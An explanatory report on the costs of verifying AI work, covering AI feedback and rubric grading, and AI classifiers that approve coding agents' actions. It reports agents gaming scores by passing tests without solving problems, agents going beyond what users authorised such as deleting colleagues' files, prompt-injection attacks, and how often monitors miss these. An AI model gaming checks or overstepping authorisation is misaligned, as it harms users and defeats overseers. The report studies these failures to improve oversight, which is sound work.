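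Trusting the AI too much loses more than it saves. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and the worker believes it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the worker saves about 12 minutes a task, but the extra errors leave a total loss of 33 minutes. An employer who measures only how long the work takes would reward this worker.

Lijo tested this last prediction with AI models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 30 percent of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model missed no wrong figures in 40 briefs. When the prompt gave a rate of 3 percent, the model looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in nine of the 40. It corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so it missed errors only because it checked fewer figures.

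The prompt also stated what a check and an error would cost, so the experiment mainly shows that one model followed the arithmetic it was given. It isn't direct evidence about human reviewers, but it matters to anyone who sets up an AI reviewer, because an outdated error rate in the instructions could make the AI skip most checks.

In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 briefs without an error before Lijo planted any mistakes. At the costs given in the prompt, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify stopping the review.

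### Do firms buy the right amount of checking?

Whoever decides whether to check may bear only part of the loss from an error. Suppose an undetected error in the opening example wastes 600 minutes in total, 450 of them customers' time. The firm loses only 150 minutes, which is less than 185, so it doesn't check, even though checking would be well worth the time for everyone together. The firm's interests conflict with everyone else's, as the worker's did with the employer's, which suggests that firms will check too little.

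*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a whole economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents use part of it for the firm's work and divert the rest to earning a good-looking score, for example by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Firms can pay for verification, which here means measures such as hidden tests that make an undeserved score harder to get, rather than a person reading each output.

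The agents' goals in the model also include their firm's profit, so they divert less capacity when useful work is more profitable. A firm buys verification expecting its agent to move a certain amount of capacity back to useful work at current wages. But when every firm does this, production expands and competition for workers raises wages. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, so the agents move back less capacity than the firms expected. If this were the only effect, firms would be buying too much verification, and people would be better off if all firms bought slightly less.

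Diversion may also raise the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy, such as the failure of a system that many firms share. Each firm ignores its own small contribution to this risk, which pushes firms towards too little verification. Pinter finds that either effect can be larger, so the model doesn't establish whether firms buy too much or too little verification overall.

The model's result is clearer for how firms divide their money between AI capacity and verification. Suppose all firms move a little spending from capacity to verification, starting from the split they would choose for themselves. They have less capacity, but their agents waste less of it, and at first useful output stays the same. Diversion falls, however, and so does the shared risk, which encourages the agents to do more useful work. As long as there is some shared risk, the shift makes people better off, even in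 cases where buying more verification without cutting capacity would not.

The argument that firms verify too much requires that the agents respond to profits and that enough firms act at once to move wages. It gives little reason to think that a hospital or a law firm has its staff read too many AI drafts. The simpler example is a better guide for them, and the remedy there is liability. The firm in that example loses 150 minutes from an error and doesn't check, but it would if customers could recover from it just 36 of the 450 minutes they lose.

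## How much of the labelling and grading can AI take over?

Human judgements are expensive for developers training a model, much as they are for companies checking one, so it makes sense to use them where they add most. Developers have four main ways to get more training from each judgement. They can choose the most informative items to label, write rules that label many items at once, let a model give the feedback, or have a model apply a rubric that people wrote.

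### Choosing which items to label

In active learning, people first label a small random sample, and the developer trains a model on it. The model then predicts labels for the remaining items, and software picks the items with the least certain predictions. People label those, the developer trains the model again, and the cycle repeats until more labels stop improving the model. For example, if a model that reads addresses gives a pictured digit a 99.9 percent chance of being a one, a label confirming it adds almost nothing, so people's time is better spent on a digit that could equally be a one or a seven.

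In simple cases, a program needs far fewer labels if it can choose which examples are labelled. Suppose a college admitted everyone above a certain exam mark, and a program has to find that mark from a ranked list of 1,000 past applicants. Each label shows whether the college admitted one of them. Finding the exact cut-off takes 667 labels on average if applicants are chosen at random, but ten if the program always picks the applicant in the middle of the range still in doubt.

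Real problems are rarely this simple. One wrong label early on would send the program into the wrong half of the list, so active learning needs careful labellers. Some uncertain items are unreadable, and labelling them teaches the model nothing useful. The software also won't pick items that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Because the chosen items are unusually hard, people have to label a separate random sample to test the model.

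People still supply every label that the model learns from. They supply fewer labels, but each one probably takes longer because the remaining items are harder.

### Writing rules instead of labels

Suppose a company wants to train a model to find complaints among 60,000 customer emails. Labelling them all at 24 seconds each would take 400 hours. An employee could instead write a rule that an email containing "refund" is probably a complaint, another that a customer's third email in a week probably is, and another that an email opening with "thank you" probably isn't. Each rule gives a provisional label to the emails it covers and no label to the rest.

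The rules will sometimes contradict each other, so software has to weigh them. Snorkel, a system that Stanford researchers introduced in 2017, estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for workers. Suppose the refund rule is right 80 percent of the time, the third-email rule 70 percent and the thank-you rule 60 percent. If all three apply to an email, their mistakes are independent and complaints are as common as other emails, the odds that it is a complaint are

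(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 6.2 to 1,

or 86 percent. The developer then trains a model on these probabilities. The model can pick up clues that no rule mentions, so it can also judge emails that none of the rules cover.

Here the employee supplies the reasons behind the labels, plus some hand-labelled emails for testing. This works well when people can put their reasons into words, but badly for handwriting, because hardly anyone can state a rule for recognising a seven. Rules written by one person may also share blind spots, in which case their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

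### Letting a model give the feedback

Language models can follow an instruction such as "choose the more accurate summary", so developers no longer have to reduce a judgement to keywords. AI feedback means labels or grades that a model produces in place of a person.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran an influential early test, reported in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first posted online in 2023). They gave a model Reddit posts, each with two summaries. The prompt described what makes a good summary and asked the model to reason about both before choosing one. Models can favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers had the model judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a second model to write summaries. They then did the same with human labels, and repeated the comparison for two kinds of chatbot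 conversation.

| What human evaluators found | Trained on AI feedback | Trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the model without feedback | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the model without feedback | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (64% without feedback) | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators who compared the two trained models directly had no clear preference between them on summaries or helpfulness. Both models wrote longer summaries than the original model, which raised their scores. After an adjustment for length, the rates at which evaluators preferred their summaries to the original model's fell from 71 and 73 percent to 59 and 61 percent.

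Lee and colleagues estimated the cost from list prices. At GPT-4's prices at the time, reading 830 tokens (words or parts of words) and writing 61, twice over, cost

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057,

or about $0.06 a comparison. Google's human labelling service charged about 11 cents for 50 words, so a post and two summaries, at 304 words, cost $0.67. For 93,000 comparisons, that is about $5,600 for AI labels and $62,000 for human ones. Neither figure includes setting up the work or training the labellers.

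Combining the two kinds of feedback didn't improve on human feedback alone. The reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted which summary people would prefer 74.2 percent of the time, against 79.3 percent for the one trained on human labels, but the summaries it led to were about as good.

People still had to define a good answer and check the result. In one comparison, two AI labellers differed only in their prompts. One prompt just asked for the better summary, while the other defined a good summary in detail and asked for reasoning. Evaluators preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt 59 percent of the time. They also rated the finished models' answers about 18,000 times.

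### A model in the crowd

Early claims that GPT-4 labelled text better than crowd workers often relied on comparisons with individual workers, although buyers normally combine several workers' answers. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison. In this study, 415 Mechanical Turk workers sorted 3,177 pieces of text from the abstracts of 200 scientific papers into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". Each piece got 20 labels through each of two interfaces. The researchers removed poor workers between batches and tried eight ways of combining the answers. A biomedical expert's labels served as the answer key.

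| Who labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd, simple majority vote, better interface | 47.7% |
| Crowd, best method of removing and weighting workers | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| A computer science PhD student | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 and the crowd, best combination | 87.5% |

Combining the crowd's labels with GPT-4's beat either alone in only two of the 16 combinations of interface and method. Both gains came where the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. A buyer without correct labels to check against wouldn't know which two combinations to choose, and a wrong choice could produce worse labels than GPT-4 alone.

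Labelling an abstract cost about $8.47 with 20 workers and about 31 cents with five runs of GPT-4. The best combination of the two got 0.6 more pieces right per abstract than GPT-4 alone, so if it used all 20 workers, each extra correct label cost about $14. That might be reasonable for a test set that many people will use, but not for most training data.

### Correcting only the doubtful labels

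In the study by He and colleagues, workers labelled every item, including those that were easy for GPT-4. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines AI feedback with the idea behind active learning, so that people see only the labels most likely to be wrong.

GPT-4o labels every pair of answers by choosing the better one. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and then uses it to score both answers in each pair. Software subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near or below zero suggests that the pair is hard to judge or that GPT-4o chose the wrong answer. If GPT-4o usually chose summaries that included the writer's question but once chose a summary without it, that pair would fall towards the bottom of a list sorted from the largest gap to the smallest.

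The software keeps the labels at the top of the list and reverses those at the very bottom, which are probably wrong. People label the pairs just above these. The next round leaves out many of the doubtful pairs that nobody has checked, and counts each human label four times so that the machine labels don't outweigh the human ones. The developer then trains a new reward model and repeats the process. To reduce human labelling further, the process uses only a random quarter of the data. Each round uses human labels for 1 percent of the whole dataset.

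Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, one with 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers and the other with 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The table gives accuracy on new pairs.

| | Chatbot answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model after people label 6% or 7% of pairs | 89.6% (6%) | 88.0% (7%) |
| New reward model, after the first relabels all the data | 91.8% | 89.6% |

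On the chatbot data, a human label on a pair chosen this way raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a pair chosen at random. In a version that began with a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels left accuracy at about 75 percent, while five rounds with them raised it to 87.7 percent.

But the human labels in this experiment came from existing public datasets, and Xu and colleagues considered many of them wrong. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction, which was 25 percent of the chatbot labels and 20 percent of the summary labels. They used the resulting labels both as the answer key and in place of new human corrections.

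Making the key therefore took all of the human labels, not just 6 or 7 percent. The simulated labellers also never made a mistake, even on the hardest pairs. The original labellers agreed with the key on only 75 and 80 percent of pairs, about as often as GPT-4o did. The key may also suit the method unusually well, because a reward model had removed the labels that didn't fit a pattern.

Xu and colleagues reply that people with far fewer pairs to label would make fewer errors, and that models trained on the cleaned labels did better than those trained on the originals. Both points are reasonable, but a company would need experts, or several people labelling each pair, to get labels this clean. With five people per pair, labelling 6 percent of the pairs would take as many judgements as labelling 30 percent with one person each. The experiment is good evidence that targeting human labels works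 much better than spreading them at random, but weaker evidence that 6 percent is enough.

### Having a model apply people's rubrics

An expert writes a rubric, such as the one for the bakery's oven, only once. A grading model gets the question, an answer and one criterion at a time, and gives a short explanation with a verdict of true or false. Ordinary software then adds up the points. If a model in training makes 1,000 attempts at the bakery question, the grading model makes 5,000 judgements, one for each of the five criteria on every attempt.

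Legal tests have converged on this design since 2025, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading. It concludes that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else does. In finance, *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a model's grades had a correlation of 0.20 with an expert's without a rubric and 0.63 with one (0 means no relation, and 1 a perfect match in pattern). Human graders using the rubric reached 0.97, so they were still much better substitutes for the expert than the model was.

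In law, the grading model in *LexRubric* (2026) agreed with experts on 79 percent of criteria. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.59, the same as between pairs of human experts in PRBench. The questions were different, but the match suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the criteria rather than the model. Each expert cost about $1.50 per answer.

A grader this accurate can still rank models. Suppose it gets one criterion in five wrong at random. An answer that meets 16 of 20 criteria will score 68 percent on average instead of 80, and one that meets eight will score 44 instead of 40, so the better answer will usually still score higher. In training, consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If a grader gives credit for citing any statute, the model it trains will learn to cite statutes whether or not they are relevant.

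Results vary most in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported correlations between models' grades and experts'. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low figures came mainly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts graded on several qualities. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the grades are right, because a model that scored every answer ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

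*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five model graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends testing a grader against clinicians on each criterion separately, since a model that is good at spotting missing facts may be bad at judging whether a treatment is safe.

Model graders also have faults. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) says that they tend to favour text they wrote themselves, and that they can give very consistent marks that hardly match people's. It cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large model did. In the study described in *AI Consilium*, however, panels helped only a little, perhaps because models often make the same mistakes.

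People therefore still supply the rubric and audit the AI grader. A developer needs about 250 expert judgements to measure a grader's agreement with experts to within about five percentage points when that agreement is near 80 percent. Eleven criteria require about 2,700. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, checked its graders against physicians on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models.

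An audit's size doesn't depend on how many answers the model will grade afterwards. The same 2,700 judgements could support 10,000 grades or a million, so auditing needs far fewer people than grading did, unless the tasks or the grading model change often.

### When the workers use AI themselves

Some people who pay for human judgement have been getting AI feedback without knowing it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a detector on ChatGPT summaries and earlier human ones, and recorded workers' keystrokes as a check. The detector classified 15 or 21 of the 46 summaries (33 or 46 percent) as written by a language model, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from 20 to 61 percent.

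Later figures for AI use vary widely by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Looking mainly for people who copied the questions out and pasted answers in, they suspected AI use by 8 percent of participants on Prolific, which is popular with academic researchers, and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. These are suspicions based on behaviour, and about two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The task was also an opinion survey rather than labelling, though both are easy to paste into a chatbot.

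When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk to prevent AI use, suspected use fell to at least 27.5 percent, but 29 percent of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Suspected AI users didn't finish any faster than the others, so speed didn't help to identify them. Asking participants whom they would like to have dinner with worked better, because 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other participants.

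In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that appeared to come from AI, and six of the 44 had left them in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

A buyer who pays human prices for AI answers is overpaying, but losing the independence of workers' answers can do more harm. If three out of five workers paste the same model's answer, that answer always wins a majority vote, and the result is only as accurate as the model. Weighting workers by how often they agree with each other makes this worse, because the three who copied look the most reliable.

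It also undermines audits. Suppose a grading model agrees with people 80 percent of the time, but 30 percent of the "human" labels in the audit secretly come from the same model. The measured agreement will be

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86 percent.

The developer would overestimate the grader. Human labels are therefore most valuable as a check on AI, and hidden AI use does the most damage there. The case of the retail specialist who turned off her monitoring software shows that paying experts more doesn't remove the problem.

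### Replacing people or moving them to other work

One view is that AI feedback replaces people, and another is that it moves them from labelling to writing standards and auditing. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, takes the second view. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), he argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, because every job will need its own agents and somebody has to show how each job is done. His opinion is weak evidence because he sells that knowledge, but his customers' spending is better evidence.

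AI labs are still buying more human judgement from the supplier Mercor, although they have had cheap AI feedback for years. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that build AI models. These figures are from The Information, relayed in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of the revenue goes to contractors. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that by August Mercor said it was paying them more than $4 million a day, twice the earlier figure from Bloomberg.

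However, they now buy different things. Mercor mainly sells professionals' rubrics and evaluations, and this year it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds replicas of business software for agents to practise in. The case for replacing people with AI is strong for ordinary comparisons and simple text labels. In Google's tests, AI feedback did as well as human feedback at less than a tenth of the estimated cost. GPT-4 alone beat the best crowd, and Mechanical Turk has closed.

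So the spending has moved to standards and expert grading, but most of the workers haven't moved with it. Someone who used to sort abstracts for 30 cents each usually can't start writing legal rubrics. Auditing won't employ many of these workers either, because it requires few judgements, and those usually have to come from experts.

AI may soon take over writing the grading standards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a medical study in which models wrote and repeatedly refined rubrics that ranked answers as consistently as physicians did with one another, at a thousandth of the cost. It also describes a financial test for which software drafts the criteria and an expert then reviews them, as with Xpertbench. Editing a draft takes the expert less time than writing the criteria, but the expert may miss flaws because the draft looks plausible.

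Mercor's own forecasts suggest that a smaller share of its revenue will go to people. The company expects its gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. If contractors remain its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two-thirds to 44 percent. Their total pay would still rise if Mercor's annual revenue, which was running at $2 billion in June, grew beyond about $3 billion.

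## Can AI approve the actions of other AI systems?

Some supervision has to happen before an agent acts, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Coding agents used to ask the user to approve each command. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began using a second AI model for this, and Anthropic tested people and the model on the same commands.

### Asking before every command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally showed its user each command and waited for permission to run it. Users approved 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

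Anthropic suspects that many users approve command prompts by reflex, a problem called approval fatigue. The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of this by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People also have more reasons to refuse a plan than a command, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted.

Users' behavior is better evidence that they found the prompts a burden. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with no permission checks. For those sessions, the alternative to automated approval was no review.

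### How the second model decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the replacement. Simple rules allow harmless actions, such as reading or searching files, and edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later in the version history. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a model called the classifier.

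The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and Anthropic instructs it to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and this second decision is final. Most actions pass the quick filter, so the slower check rarely runs.

The classifier is given the user's request and the action the agent is trying to take, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. For example, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name on a shared computer and tries to delete it. The classifier should block the deletion because the job might belong to a colleague.

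When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. It has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

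### The test with 1,053 people

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

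The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. The table shows how often they agreed. Anthropic gives some of the figures, and the rest are worked out from those by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

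Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but 5 percent of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so adding a person after the classifier would help even less than the testers' average catch rate of 13.6 percent suggests.

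People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so part of this drop could come from differences between the people who had short sessions and those who had long ones.

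But fatigue within a session can't be the main reason for the low scores, because people missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some had probably learned to click through such prompts before they joined the study, and others may not have understood the command. The rarity of dangerous commands may also matter. Only one prompt per session was dangerous by design, whereas defects were common in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, and people there caught a larger share of the silent ones.

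The study is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they see them among many routine ones, but weaker evidence about how often developers do this at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a classifier may do worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic also does not report false alarms for this study. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent means little without a separate test on harmless actions.

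### Evidence from real work

Anthropic had run such a test in March. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier's false alarm rate was 0.4 percent. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it missed 17 percent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might respond by overwriting the project's shared history, which the user probably did not intend.

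Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode.

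These were real projects with real losses, which the testers' study lacked. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each command themselves. That alone could make manual approval look more dangerous.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in at least 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, and the ranking could reverse. Anthropic doesn't report the actual percentages of sessions flagged. The result agrees with the testers' study, but it can't establish on its own that auto mode is safer.

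### What happens in 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. The table uses the March rates to estimate what a person would still have to deal with, first with the quick filter alone and then with the slower check added.

| | Quick filter alone | Quick filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
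| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The full system blocks about 48 actions, of which 40 are harmless, and misses 1.7 dangerous ones. Dangerous actions are so rare that five in six blocks are mistakes, even with a false alarm rate of only 0.4 percent.

The slower check removes about 809 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. The check is worth having unless one dangerous action does more harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent tries another way. For changes to a payment system, though, a company might reasonably choose the stricter filter.

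Sending those 809 false alarms to a person wouldn't obviously recover the missing dangerous action. The person would see one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones, the same situation in which the testers did badly.

The person's job also changes from approving to intervening. A user who once answered many prompts now gets one only when repeated blocks stop the agent or it needs an answer. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop." Some experienced users had made a similar move before auto mode existed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent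 of work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits what its commands can affect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by OpenAI staff (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), describes a separate agent that reviews any action that needs access outside the sandbox.

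In an illustration using 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. An AI reviewer looked at the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, and reading those requests carefully would take six hours at 30 seconds each.

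The reviewer missed 9.7 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, which came from real cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security and can't judge what happens inside the sandbox.

Both systems also have to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test this. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automated reviewer. But an average of only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without the classifier, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. The case for a checker is clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol, because 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded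 when it had full access and no reviewer.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Independent tests have produced much worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. This was partly because 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something were allowed by a rule and never reached the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the actions it did assess that went too far. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because the tasks were so different.

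In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks to find out why. They tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request doesn't state this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

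Of 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Miss rate, rules unstated | Miss rate, rules stated | False alarm rate, rules unstated | False alarm rate, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
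| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules reduced both kinds of mistake. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help, because it can't enforce limits that haven't been stated. With the original requests, Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 bad actions, and a more capable OpenAI model missed 82.

The agents improved even more than the checkers when given the rules. All three repeated the 128 tasks, and none proposed an action that went too far in any of the 384 runs. A sentence from the user at the start therefore prevented more of these actions than a checker could catch later. However, the rules were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and a busy user would probably leave something out.

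### The checking that moves elsewhere

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that verification moves to other stages when people stop watching each step, so fewer approval prompts don't necessarily mean less checking. Before the work starts, somebody has to decide what the agent may do. While it runs, the system has to keep evidence and pause at the right moments. Afterwards, somebody has to check the result, repair any damage and answer anyone who objects. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox, because agents are more useful when people watch them less, but then depend more on whatever replaces the watching.

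They audited 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. The table shows how many of the 63 documents clearly described each part of this system.

| Part of the system | Clearly described, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| A pause before an important action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to repair the damage | 2 |
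| A way for affected people to object | 1 |

The audit shows that outsiders can learn much more about what agents do than about how anyone would stop or correct them. It doesn't show that most agents lack these protections. Many documents described them partially, companies may not publish everything they have, and researchers describing a new tool have little reason to discuss complaints. One person also did most of the coding, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative.

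In software projects, checking can move from approving an agent's actions to reviewing its finished code. An agent that no longer stops for approval can work overnight and leave a finished pull request for the morning, as agents do at Nuro, the self-driving company. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25 percent more pull requests. These users chose the mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase. But if the mode does increase output, somebody has more code to review, and most of the reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues already had more to review than before.

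Reviewing a finished change can be a better use of time than approving 200 commands, because the reviewer sees the whole result. But it comes too late to prevent some mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an agent's tests may have contacted outside services, or that it may already have changed code that colleagues share. Reversing the code change wouldn't undo those effects.

A different design checks the effects of a command before they become permanent. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the original code in another, so reading the command isn't always enough. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in a sandbox and records what it changes. A model then reads a short report of those effects and either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

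When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with their system, the share of tasks on one benchmark that ended in harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. On harmless tasks designed to look identical to dangerous ones, their checking model wrongly blocked 61.8 percent when given only the conversation and 1.0 percent when also given the actions' effects. The method can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a sent message, so the sandbox has to block network access.

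They also compared their system with one that showed the agent its changes afterwards and let it undo them. On tasks with hidden dangers, 35.3 percent ended in harm with that system and 7.8 percent with theirs. The systems differed in more than timing, since the agent judged its own work in that system and a separate model judged it in theirs. Still, the result supports the argument that keeping a good record of changes doesn't replace checking them at the right moment.

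The opposing case therefore shows that automated approval doesn't make supervision disappear, but not that automated approval is a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo don't want to go back to having people approve every command, and they agree that constant requests lead to fatigue. Not all of the saved work comes back in another form, either. Yang and colleagues needed only eight written rules to cover all 128 tasks, in which the agents' original runs had produced 360 actions for the checkers to judge.

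### What stays with people

The case for keeping a person involved is clearest for plans. A user who rejects 39 percent of plans gives the agent information it lacked about what the user wants. Reading one plan also takes far less attention than judging every command that follows from it.

People also set the classifier's policy. A company using auto mode can specify which servers and code repositories to trust, and which actions to block even when an employee asks for them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real but notes that the classifier still allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm. The two approaches work together, since a classifier's mistake matters less if the agent can't reach the customer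 database.

The user still has to decide what to do when the agent can't find an acceptable way to continue. These decisions are rare but harder than the old approval prompts, because the user has to work out what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier kept blocking it. Someone who has spent months clicking "approve" is poorly prepared for this, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

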